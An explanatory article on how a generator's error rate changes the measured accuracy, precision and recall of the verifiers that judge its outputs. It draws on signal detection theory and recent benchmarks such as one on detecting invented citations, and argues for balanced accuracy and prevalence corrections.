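# How a generator's error rate changes the measured accuracy of its verifier

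## Verifiers, error rates and the measures used to score them

A verifier is a model or a person that judges whether the outputs of another system, the generator, are correct. In machine learning, both are often language models. For example, the generator may write solutions to mathematics problems, while the verifier reads each problem and its solution and accepts or rejects the solution without seeing the reference answer. Developers use verifiers to filter a generator's outputs, to choose among many attempts at the same problem, and to estimate how often a model fails. Researchers evaluate the verifier itself by comparing its verdicts with the reference answers.

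Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used this arrangement with 2,347 problems from eight mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to competition questions. Each of fifteen language models attempted every problem 64 times. A program that compares mathematical expressions checked the final answers, and a language model then looked for right answers that the program had missed. Only the final answer counted, so a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was marked correct. The same fifteen models then served as verifiers. Each wrote out its reasoning about a solution and ended with a verdict, "Correct" or "Incorrect".

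A generator's accuracy, written p, is the share of its outputs that are correct. Zhou and colleagues call it the pass rate. The error rate is 1 − p. Medical statisticians call the corresponding figure for a disease its prevalence or base rate, and both terms also appear in work on verifiers.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Suppose that a generator writes 100 solutions, 80 of them correct and 20 wrong, and that a verifier judges them all. With invented but plausible figures, the result might look like this:

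| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 72 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 80 |
| Wrong solutions | 4 (false positives) | 16 (true negatives) | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

"Positive" means "correct" throughout, so a false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. All the usual measures of a single set of verdicts come from the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

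| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| True negative rate (TNR), or error recall | Share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False acceptance rate | Share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, 1 − TNR | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Acceptance precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 72/76 = 0.95 |
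| Flag precision | Share of rejected outputs that are wrong | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| Raw accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 88/100 = 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of TPR and TNR | (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85 |
| Youden's J | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0.70 |
| Verifier gain | Acceptance precision minus generator accuracy | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |

TPR and TNR divide by the row totals, so each covers only one kind of solution. The two precisions divide by the column totals, which include both correct and wrong solutions, so the figures can seem contradictory. The verifier in the example rejects only one in ten correct solutions, but one in three of the solutions it rejects is correct, because there are four times as many correct solutions as wrong ones.

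Raw accuracy is the mean of TPR and TNR, weighted by the generator's accuracy p and its error rate 1 − p. It equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR, which in the example is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88. Balanced accuracy instead gives each rate a fixed weight of one half.

Youden's J measures the same thing as balanced accuracy on a different scale. A perfect verifier scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. A negative score means that the verdicts would improve if reversed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures always rank verifiers the same way. Both are in current use. The main metric in *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that language models write to check AI agents' work, is J multiplied by 100, calculated as TPR + TNR − 100 with both rates in percent and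 averaged over tasks.

Verifier gain measures how much accuracy improves when a user keeps only the outputs the verifier accepts. In the example, a solution picked at random has an 80% chance of being correct, and one picked at random from the accepted solutions has a 95% chance. Zhou and colleagues compute a version of this measure separately for each problem. They take the share of accepted solutions that are correct, average these shares over all problems, and subtract the generator's pass rate. Where a verifier rejects all 64 attempts at a problem, they use the generator's overall pass rate instead.

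Papers differ in two conventions, which can mislead a reader who compares them. The first is the meaning of "positive". Work on safety violations or error detection often calls the bad case positive. When Collot and colleagues give a recall of 0.76 for a judge that looks for violations, that is a TNR in the terms used above, since it is the share of bad outputs that the judge catches. Swapping the labels turns recall into TNR and TNR into recall, but precision becomes a different measure. The verifier in the example has a precision of 0.95 under one convention and 0.67 under the other.

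The other difference is in how they score a missing or unreadable verdict, which can occur when a verifier reaches its length limit, crashes or returns garbled output. Zhou and colleagues count such a case as half an acceptance and half a rejection, while *VerifierBench* keeps it in the denominator and gives no credit for it. A verifier that never returned a usable verdict would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The two rules give nearly the same score for a verifier that seldom fails to return a usable verdict.

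### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many verifiers can give a score as well as a yes or no. A person can rate their confidence on a five-point scale. A language model asked to answer YES or NO assigns each word a probability before answering, and the probability of YES can serve as a score. Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold, the score above which the verifier accepts an output. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong outputs through but also rejects more correct ones.

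The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against the false acceptance rate for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the verifier rejects everything, to (1, 1), where it accepts everything. Scores unrelated to correctness produce the straight diagonal between these points, and good scores produce a curve that bulges toward the upper left corner. The verifier in the example has one fixed threshold, so it occupies the single point (0.20, 0.90). The point's height above the diagonal, 0.90 − 0.20, is Youden's J.

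A verifier's discrimination is how well its scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises this across all thresholds. An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and an AUROC of 1 means that every correct output scores higher than every wrong one.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) interprets the area as the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counted as half. In its radiology example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, from 1 ("definitely normal") to 5 ("definitely abnormal"). If only a rating of 5 counts as a call of "abnormal", the reader finds 33 of the 51 abnormal scans and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones. If a 4 counts as well, the reader finds 44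 and wrongly flags 13. These results give two points on the ROC curve. The area can be calculated without the curve, by comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one, for 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the ratings were equal in 310, so the area is (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893. This calculation uses only the order of the ratings and requires no assumption about how they are distributed.

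The same pair-counting works for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, if "accept" counts as a score of 1 and "reject" as 0. If we draw one correct and one wrong solution at random, the verifier from the table accepts the correct one and rejects the wrong one with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. It gives both the same verdict with probability 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26, and these ties count half. The total is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, which equals the balanced accuracy, as it does for any TPR and TNR.

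An AUROC computed from verdicts and one computed from graded scores are therefore different quantities, even for the same verifier on the same outputs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares the two for language models that judge answers to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the run with Google's Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.703 for the YES/NO verdicts and 0.848 for the probability of YES. In the run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the figures were 0.582 and 0.873. The differences came entirely from how the probability ranked answers that had received the same verdict.

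### The two-bell-curve model

Signal detection theory can serve as a simple model of where a verifier's scores come from. Psychologists developed it for experiments in which a person has to say whether a faint tone was present. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list other problems of the same form, including lie detection, medical diagnosis and industrial inspection. Checking solutions is another such problem.

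In the model, the verifier's evidence that an output is correct is a single number. This number varies even among correct outputs and among wrong ones, because some errors look convincing and some correct solutions look odd. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0 for wrong outputs and another centred on a higher value, called d′ ("d-prime"), for correct outputs. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The curves overlap less as d′ increases, and at d′ = 0 they coincide, so the verifier can only guess.

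The threshold is a vertical line through this picture. The part of the right-hand curve beyond the line is the TPR, and the part of the left-hand curve beyond it is the false acceptance rate. Stanislaw and Todorov work through the case of d′ = 2 with the threshold at 0.5, where the verifier accepts 93% of correct outputs and 31% of wrong ones. Moving the line while the curves stay in place gives the other rows of this table:

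| Threshold (d′ = 2) | TPR | False acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy writes that d′ determines which ROC curve the observer is on, and the threshold determines the observer's position along it.

The last column follows from a short calculation. It needs the function Φ (the Greek letter phi), which turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve's area that lies to the left of it. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Only 5% lies to the left of −1.64, so Φ(−1.64) = 0.05. Now draw one correct and one wrong output at random and subtract the wrong one's score from the correct one's. The difference again follows a bell curve. Its centre is d′ and its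 variance is 1 + 1 = 2, which makes its standard deviation √2. The correct output wins the comparison whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

For d′ = 1 this gives 0.76, for d′ = 2 it gives 0.92 and for d′ = 3 it gives 0.98.

One can also use the model to calculate d′ from a table of outcomes. The verifier in the first example accepts 20% of wrong solutions, so its threshold is 0.84, the point with 20% of the left-hand curve to its right. It accepts 90% of correct solutions, so the centre of the right-hand curve is 1.28 above the threshold. Therefore d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, which implies an AUROC of 0.93.

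This last step assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which a single table of verdicts cannot test. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width the more doubtful part of this assumption, and note that testing requires graded ratings. If the curve for correct outputs has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the AUROC becomes Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), a formula that *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* uses to compare observers. With μ = 2, the AUROC is 0.92 if σ = 1 but 0.87 if σ = 1.5. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies the theory to language models, allowing unequal widths and treating each confidence level as a separate threshold.

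### Comparing one verifier across several generators

The two-bell-curve model does not depend on how many outputs come from each curve. A generator that is right half the time and one that is right 99% of the time could produce the same two curves, d′ and AUROC, but their tables of outcomes would look very different.

People compare a verifier's scores across generators to learn whether the available checkers, human or machine, can still tell when work is wrong as models get better at producing solutions, code or arguments. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison directly by having each of fifteen verifiers judge solutions from each of fifteen generators. But generators differ in their error rates, and the error rate affects raw accuracy and both precisions through the row totals of the table. A drop in one of these scores may mean that the verifier has become worse at telling right from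 wrong, or only that it judged a different mix of outputs. The mix can also change TPR and TNR by shifting the verifier's threshold. Landy shows that an ideal observer who expects mostly signals should say yes on weaker evidence.

Researchers can partly control the mix of correct and wrong solutions that a verifier sees. Zhou and colleagues gave their verifiers eight solutions per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong when the 64 attempts contained enough of each. Very easy and very hard problems often do not produce enough of both, and when nearly all outputs are right, or nearly all wrong, there are few cases of the rarer kind on which to test the verifier.

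Researchers deal with the error rate in four ways. Some report balanced accuracy, which gives correct and wrong outputs equal weight however many there are of each. Others report AUROC, which compares the verifier's scores for correct and wrong outputs across all thresholds. A third approach is to test the verifier only on outputs that contain an error and report the share it rejects. The fourth is to leave the error rate in the measure and score the verifier by its acceptance precision, its gain or a similar figure on the mix of outputs the generator actually produces.

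## What happens to accuracy, precision and recall when only the error rate falls

Suppose a generator improves while its verifier stays the same. The verifier still accepts the same share of correct outputs (TPR) and rejects the same share of wrong ones (TNR), but it receives fewer wrong ones. Any change in the other measures therefore comes from the generator alone. Real verifiers rarely have such constant rates. Zhou and colleagues found that TPR approached 1 as generators improved, while TNR changed considerably. The fixed case is still useful because it shows how much the generator alone can change a verifier's score.

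### Raw accuracy as a weighted average

The weighted average for raw accuracy comes from counting right verdicts. Of N outputs, the verifier accepts TPR × pN correct ones and rejects TNR × (1 − p)N wrong ones. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for diagnostic tests, with sensitivity and specificity as the two rates and the prevalence of the disease as the weight. *Mind your prevalence!* derives it from the four cells of the outcome table. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* states that accuracy equals specificity when nobody has the disease and sensitivity when everybody has it. Likewise, a verifier's accuracy equals its TNR when the generator is always wrong and its TPR when the generator is always right.

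Between these extremes accuracy follows a straight line, which is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

accuracy = TNR + p × (TPR − TNR).

For each percentage point that the generator's error rate falls, the verifier's measured accuracy changes by TPR − TNR percentage points. A lenient verifier accepts correct outputs more reliably than it rejects wrong ones, so its accuracy rises and it seems to improve along with the generator. A strict verifier's accuracy falls, so it seems to get worse. Accuracy stays level only when the two rates are equal.

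The table below gives the raw accuracy of three invented verifiers. The strict one is the mirror image of the lenient one, and the third accepts nearly everything.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Accuracy at p = 0.10 | Accuracy at p = 0.50 | Accuracy at p = 0.95 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.885 | 0.75 |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.615 | 0.75 |
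| Accepts nearly everything | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.545 | 0.946 | 0.545 |

A developer choosing between the lenient and strict verifiers by accuracy would pick the strict one on a weak generator, where it leads by 24 percentage points, and the lenient one on a strong generator, where it leads by 27. At p = 0.95, the verifier that catches only one error in ten has the highest accuracy of the three. Raw accuracy can therefore mislead when it is used to compare one verifier's scores on different generators, or to compare different verifiers on a single generator whose outputs are mostly correct or mostly wrong.

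### One verifier at five levels of generator accuracy

The lenient verifier's two precisions change much more than its accuracy does. These figures are again calculated from fixed rates, TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60, rather than measured.

| Generator accuracy p | Raw accuracy | Acceptance precision | Flag precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
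| 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.885 | 0.977 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.897 | 0.996 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Acceptance precision rises from 0.20 to 0.996 only because the generator makes fewer errors. When p = 0.99, an output picked at random already has a 99% chance of being correct, and an output the verifier accepts is only about half a percentage point more likely to be correct.

Flag precision falls from 0.98 to 0.06 over the same range. Suppose the verifier reads 10,000 outputs. At p = 0.80, it rejects 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong outputs and 800 of the 8,000 correct ones, so 60% of its flags are justified. At p = 0.99, it rejects 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and 990 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 6% of its flags are justified. Precision falls mainly because there are far fewer wrong outputs to flag, since false alarms rise only from 800 to 990.

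When only the generator's error rate falls, someone who reviews the verifier's flags would see quality decline sharply, while someone who uses only the accepted outputs would see it improve. Neither would have learned anything about the verifier, because its error rates on correct and on incorrect outputs have not changed. F1 and other summary scores that include precision also change with the generator's error rate, as does the Matthews correlation.

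Odds make the pattern simpler. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an error rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. For a rejected output,

odds that it is wrong = (1 − p)/p × TNR/(1 − TPR).

The factor (1 − p)/p is the odds that an output is wrong before the verifier checks it, and it depends only on the generator. The factor TNR/(1 − TPR) depends only on the verifier. It is the rate at which the verifier rejects wrong outputs divided by the rate at which it rejects correct ones, which in the example is 0.60/0.10 = 6. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of an error by six, whatever the generator's error rate. When half the outputs are wrong, the odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, so a flagged output has an 86% chance of being wrong. When one in a hundred is wrong, the odds rise from 1:99 to 6:99, and that chance is about 6%.

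Acceptance works the same way. It multiplies the odds of correctness by TPR/(1 − TNR), here 0.90/0.40 = 2.25.

The formula also implies that for at least half of a verifier's flags to be justified, TNR/(1 − TPR) must be at least p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99 the ratio must be at least 99, but the example verifier's is 6. Catching every error would raise its TNR from 0.60 to 1, which would bring the ratio to only 10. To reach 99, the verifier would have to reject far fewer correct outputs, about 1% of them if it caught every error and 0.6% if it still caught 60%.

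### Invented citations as a measured case

Language models sometimes invent references when they help write papers. The detection company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and found invented citations in 53 of them. Conferences have started to screen submissions automatically, and most of the citations they screen are real. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested verifiers for this task and calculated what their precision would be at realistic error rates.

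The benchmark contains 2,526 bibliography entries, 1,036 of them valid. The valid entries come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and most describe papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues produced the false entries by altering real ones, by prompting language models to invent plausible ones and by writing difficult cases by hand. They also collected 108 false citations from published papers. The errors fall into 14 types, which range from a made-up document identifier (DOI) to a title that differs from the real one by a word or two.

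Thirteen verifiers judged a subset of 1,119 entries, of which 54% were false. Twelve were language models that couldn't look anything up, and the thirteenth was a program that checks whether an entry's DOI exists. The paper calls a false citation "positive", so its detection rate is this report's TNR and its false positive rate is 1 − TPR. The table shows five of the thirteen verifiers. The ratios and the precisions at the benchmark's own error rate are calculated from the published rates, while the precisions at a 2% error rate come from the paper.

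| Verifier | False citations rejected (TNR) | Real citations rejected (1 − TPR) | Ratio of the two | Flag precision, 54% false | Flag precision, 2% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% |
| DOI check only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 86% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% |

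At a 2% error rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the thirteen, is wrong in five of every six flags. It rejects 47.6% of false citations and 5% of real ones in both precision columns, but in the last column there are 49 real citations for each false one.

The order of the verifiers is the same in both columns because the odds formula multiplies the starting odds of an error, which are the same for every verifier at a given error rate, by each verifier's own ratio. Changing the error rate changes the starting odds for all of them alike, so the verifier with the highest ratio always has the highest flag precision. Kim and colleagues varied the error rate from 0.5% to 30% for four of the verifiers, and the order held at every step. They calculated these results by putting the rates measured on the benchmark into the formula, so the constant order follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence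 of robustness. The order could change only if the verifiers' own rates changed.

The rates did change in several other tests. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarm rate, the share of real citations it rejected, rose from 7.2% in a May 2026 run to 15.4% in a September run. With the September detection rate and the May false alarm rate, its flag precision would be about 20% at a 2% error rate, and it would overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test on 150 entries, switching between four wordings of the prompt moved a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' order stayed much the same.

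The share of false citations a verifier catches also depends on the generator. Kim and colleagues tested several verifiers on real citations and false ones that ChatGPT had written, which earlier researchers had checked by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 94% of the false citations from GPT-3.5 but only 58% of those from the newer GPT-4, and every other verifier also did worse on GPT-4's. GPT-4 made up fewer references from nothing and more often got the details of a real work slightly wrong. The set had only 169 false citations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, anyone who had measured Sonnet on GPT-3.5 and then adjusted only for the error rate would have overestimated its performance on GPT-4.

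The 2% error rate is an estimate and is probably too high. GPTZero's 53 affected papers are 1.1% of those accepted, and the share of individual citations that are false must be much lower, because most references in an affected paper are usually real. At an error rate of 0.5%, the calculated flag precision of Claude Opus 4.7 is 2.9%.

Better tools raise flag precision, but most of their flags are still wrong when the error rate is 2%. Kim and colleagues built a program that compares each entry with several databases. They excluded it from the ranking because they had developed it alongside the benchmark's list of error types. Its flag precision at that error rate is 24.8%. When they passed its undecided cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combination caught 99% of false citations and rejected 3.7% of real ones, which raises flag precision to about 35%.

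A conference would also have to decide whether it wants the highest flag precision. Among 10,000 citations, 200 of them false, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 95 and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 181 and raise roughly 1,500. That is about twelve more false alarms for each of the 86 extra catches. Kim and colleagues recommend tools with few false alarms when reviewers' time is short, and tools with high recall when missing a fabrication is much worse than making an unnecessary check.

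Lowering the error rate to 2% would reverse the order of these two models by raw accuracy, but not by flag precision. On the benchmark's mix, Claude Opus 4.7 gives the right verdict on 88% of entries and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 69%. At a 2% error rate, Claude's accuracy would be 85% and Gemini's 94%. A program that accepted every citation without checking it would score 98%.

### The comparison with accepting everything

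A verifier that accepts everything is right whenever the generator is, so its accuracy equals the generator's, p. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false statements in language models' answers, includes similarly trivial verifiers for comparison. One assigns every answer to the larger class, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the answers and its AUROC is 0.50. Another flags every answer, which gives it perfect error recall and a flag precision equal to the error rate.

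A real verifier differs from one that accepts everything only in the outputs it rejects. Each wrong output it rejects adds a right verdict, and each correct output it rejects takes one away. It therefore has the higher accuracy when

(1 − p) × TNR > p × (1 − TPR),

or in other words when more than half of its flags are justified. Solving for p gives

p < TNR/(TNR + 1 − TPR).

The verifier with TPR = 0.90 and TNR = 0.60 is less accurate than accepting everything when p is above 0.60/0.70 = 0.857. At p = 0.95, for example, its accuracy is 0.885, while accepting everything scores 0.95. Rejecting everything scores 1 − p, which is higher than the verifier's accuracy when p is below 0.31. At p = 0.10, rejecting everything scores 0.90 and the verifier scores 0.63. The verifier is therefore more accurate than both trivial policies only when the generator is right between 31% and 86% of the time.

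A verifier that loses this comparison can still be useful. At p = 0.95, filtering with the example verifier reduces the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 2.3% but discards one correct output in ten. That may be worthwhile if the generator can try again. Raw accuracy penalizes a discarded correct output and an accepted error equally, so when correct outputs vastly outnumber errors, even a small rate of wrongful rejection lowers accuracy more than catching errors raises it.

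The recent paper *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks in multiple-choice reasoning, program synthesis and multi-step problems. The meaning of this result depends on the share of candidate answers that were correct, which the abstract does not give.

Suppose first that each model judged its own ordinary attempts. The share of correct candidates is then the model's solving accuracy, so a model is "less accurate at verifying than at solving" exactly when it would score higher by accepting every candidate. A model with the example verifier's rates has a verification accuracy of 0.87 if it solves 90% of the problems, which fits the claim, and 0.78 if it solves 60%, which contradicts it. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is the same in both cases, so a finding of this kind would mostly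 reflect how good the models are at solving.

The claim would be more serious if every problem had equal numbers of correct and wrong candidates. Accepting everything would then score only 0.5, and a better baseline would be for the model to ignore the candidate's reasoning, solve the problem afresh and accept the candidate if the answers match. If the model solves a problem with probability s, it would accept a correct candidate with probability s. It would reject a wrong candidate with probability at least s, because it would do so whenever it solved the problem correctly and also whenever it made a different mistake. Its verification accuracy would therefore be at least as high as its solving accuracy. A model that verified less accurately than it solved would be doing worse than if it had never read the solution. The argument needs problems with a single right answer that is easy to compare,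 so it applies to multiple-choice questions but not to program synthesis, where two correct programs can look different.

Another finding in the same abstract, which depends less on the mix of correct and wrong candidates, is that the models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, so TPR was higher than TNR. Their accuracy would therefore have been higher on a set with a larger share of correct candidates. The models also missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. A test set with many such solutions gives a lower TNR than one with the same number of wrong candidates but more blatant errors.

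*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) suggests that as models become stronger, they get worse at verifying their own solutions and better at verifying those of models from other families. A comparison of a model's solving and verifying abilities could therefore depend on whose solutions it checks.

### Why recall sometimes changes

TPR is the recall of correct outputs, and TNR is the recall of errors. Each is calculated from only one kind of output, so the proportion of the two kinds doesn't directly affect either rate. If the verifier applies the same threshold to outputs of the same character, both rates will stay the same even if errors become ten times rarer.

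However, the kinds of outputs a generator produces can change as its error rate falls. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a language model that checked software patches and was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. The average TPR and TNR of such a verifier depend on the mix of easy and hard issues among the correct and incorrect patches, and this mix changes as a generator learns to solve harder issues. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, using separate verifier rates for each issue reduced the forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

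The threshold may also move, and then recall can change enormously with no change in discrimination. The two-bell-curve model shows how. Suppose that someone sets the threshold to make raw accuracy as high as possible. The verifier should then accept an output whenever its score makes it more likely to be correct than wrong. At a score x, correct outputs are represented by the height of the right-hand curve multiplied by p, and wrong outputs by the height of the left-hand curve multiplied by 1 − p. In this model the right-hand curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the left-hand one. Setting the two products equal and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

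x = d′/2 − ln(p/(1 − p))/d′.

When p = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the curves. As p rises, the threshold moves left and the verifier accepts outputs on weaker evidence. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical verifier with d′ = 1.5. Its figures are calculated from the model.

| Generator accuracy p | Threshold | TPR | TNR | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
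|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.856 |
| 0.90 | −0.71 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.856 |
| 0.98 | −1.84 | > 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.856 |

The verifier now catches one error in thirty instead of three in four, and its balanced accuracy falls almost to the level of guessing. Its AUROC is constant, so its scores still separate correct outputs from wrong ones exactly as well as before. Among 10,000 outputs at p = 0.98, it would reject about seven of the 200 wrong ones and four of the 9,800 correct ones. If the threshold had stayed at 0.75, the verifier would have caught 155 errors, but it would also have rejected more than 2,200 correct outputs, and its raw accuracy would have been 0.77 instead of 0.98.

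A threshold that maximises accuracy is sensible only if accepting a wrong output is no worse than rejecting a correct one. If it is k times as bad, the best threshold rises by ln(k)/d′. At p = 0.98, setting k to 49 would bring the threshold back to 0.75, its value when half the outputs were wrong.

A developer can end up with such a threshold without choosing it deliberately. Training a verifier for raw accuracy on a strong generator's outputs rewards accepting nearly everything, and a developer who tunes a threshold on recent outputs will move it in the same direction. A fixed threshold can have a similar effect if the scores shift. If a newer generator writes more polished solutions, and the verifier scores polished solutions higher whether or not they are right, a larger share of both correct and incorrect solutions will pass. TPR then rises and TNR falls, even if the two curves are as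 far apart as before.

One way to test for such shifts is to set a separate threshold for each generator so that the verifier accepts the same share of correct outputs from each. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* does this to examine an apparent link between a generator's capability and how often verifiers accept its wrong answers. The link disappears when the verifier accepts 90% of each generator's correct answers. In the calculated example, holding TPR at 0.90 would give a threshold of 0.22 and a TNR of 0.59 for all three generators.

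## The case for balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy stays constant when only the generator's error rate changes. Collot and colleagues at Meta argue for using it. They consider a developer who wants to know which of several models (the generators) breaks a rule most often, and who must first choose a judge (the verifier) to count the violations.

The developer compares the candidate judges on a "golden set" of responses with trusted labels. This set usually contains few violations because they are rare and costly to collect. Discarding acceptable responses to equalize the classes would waste expensive labels.

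Collot and colleagues therefore set three requirements for a metric. It should not change with the share of violations in the golden set. It should keep its meaning if someone swaps which class counts as positive. It should reflect performance on both classes, since missed violations and false alarms both distort the count. Raw accuracy fails the first requirement, and precision fails the first two. TPR and TNR together meet all three, but they don't determine which judge to choose when one has the higher TPR and another the higher TNR. Balanced accuracy and Youden's J each combine the two rates into one number.

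### How a verifier shrinks differences between generators

The main argument for J comes from what happens when someone uses a verifier to estimate a generator's accuracy. The verifier accepts a share TPR of the correct outputs and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones. Its acceptance rate q, which people often report as the generator's pass rate, is therefore

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) = (1 − TNR) + J × p.

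If the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on two generators, the term 1 − TNR cancels when we subtract one acceptance rate from the other:

q₂ − q₁ = J × (p₂ − p₁).

The verifier thus multiplies the true difference by J. The lenient verifier from the previous section has TPR = 0.90, TNR = 0.60 and J = 0.50. It accepts 80% of outputs from a generator that is right 80% of the time and 85% from one that is right 90% of the time, so a ten-point improvement appears as five points. The verifier that accepted nearly everything had a raw accuracy of 0.946 at p = 0.95, but its J is 0.09, so it would shrink the same improvement to less than one point.

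The first generator's pass rate equals its true accuracy only because the verifier's two kinds of mistake cancel. Per 100 outputs, the verifier wrongly accepts 8 and wrongly rejects 8. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates the accuracy of generators whose true accuracy is below the point where its mistakes cancel, and underestimates the accuracy of those above it.

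### Correcting a measured pass rate

Someone who knows the verifier's TPR and TNR can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

p = (q + TNR − 1)/J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. For the second generator above, the estimator gives (0.85 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 0.90, which is the correct value.

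Dividing by J also magnifies the random error in q. With J = 0.50 the error doubles, so a corrected estimate needs four times as many outputs to be as precise as the raw one. Uncertainty about TPR and TNR adds further error, which Lee and colleagues include in their confidence interval. When there are few labels, this added error can make the corrected estimate unusable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the formula to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's error recall was estimated from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

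A high J doesn't guarantee that the uncorrected level is right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Suppose the true share is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable posts. The measured share would be 0.19%, nearly twice the true share, although J is 0.90 and the judge would preserve 90% of any difference. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. A count of zero gives even less information. In one data set in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged no failures, and without human checks the true failure rate could have been anything.

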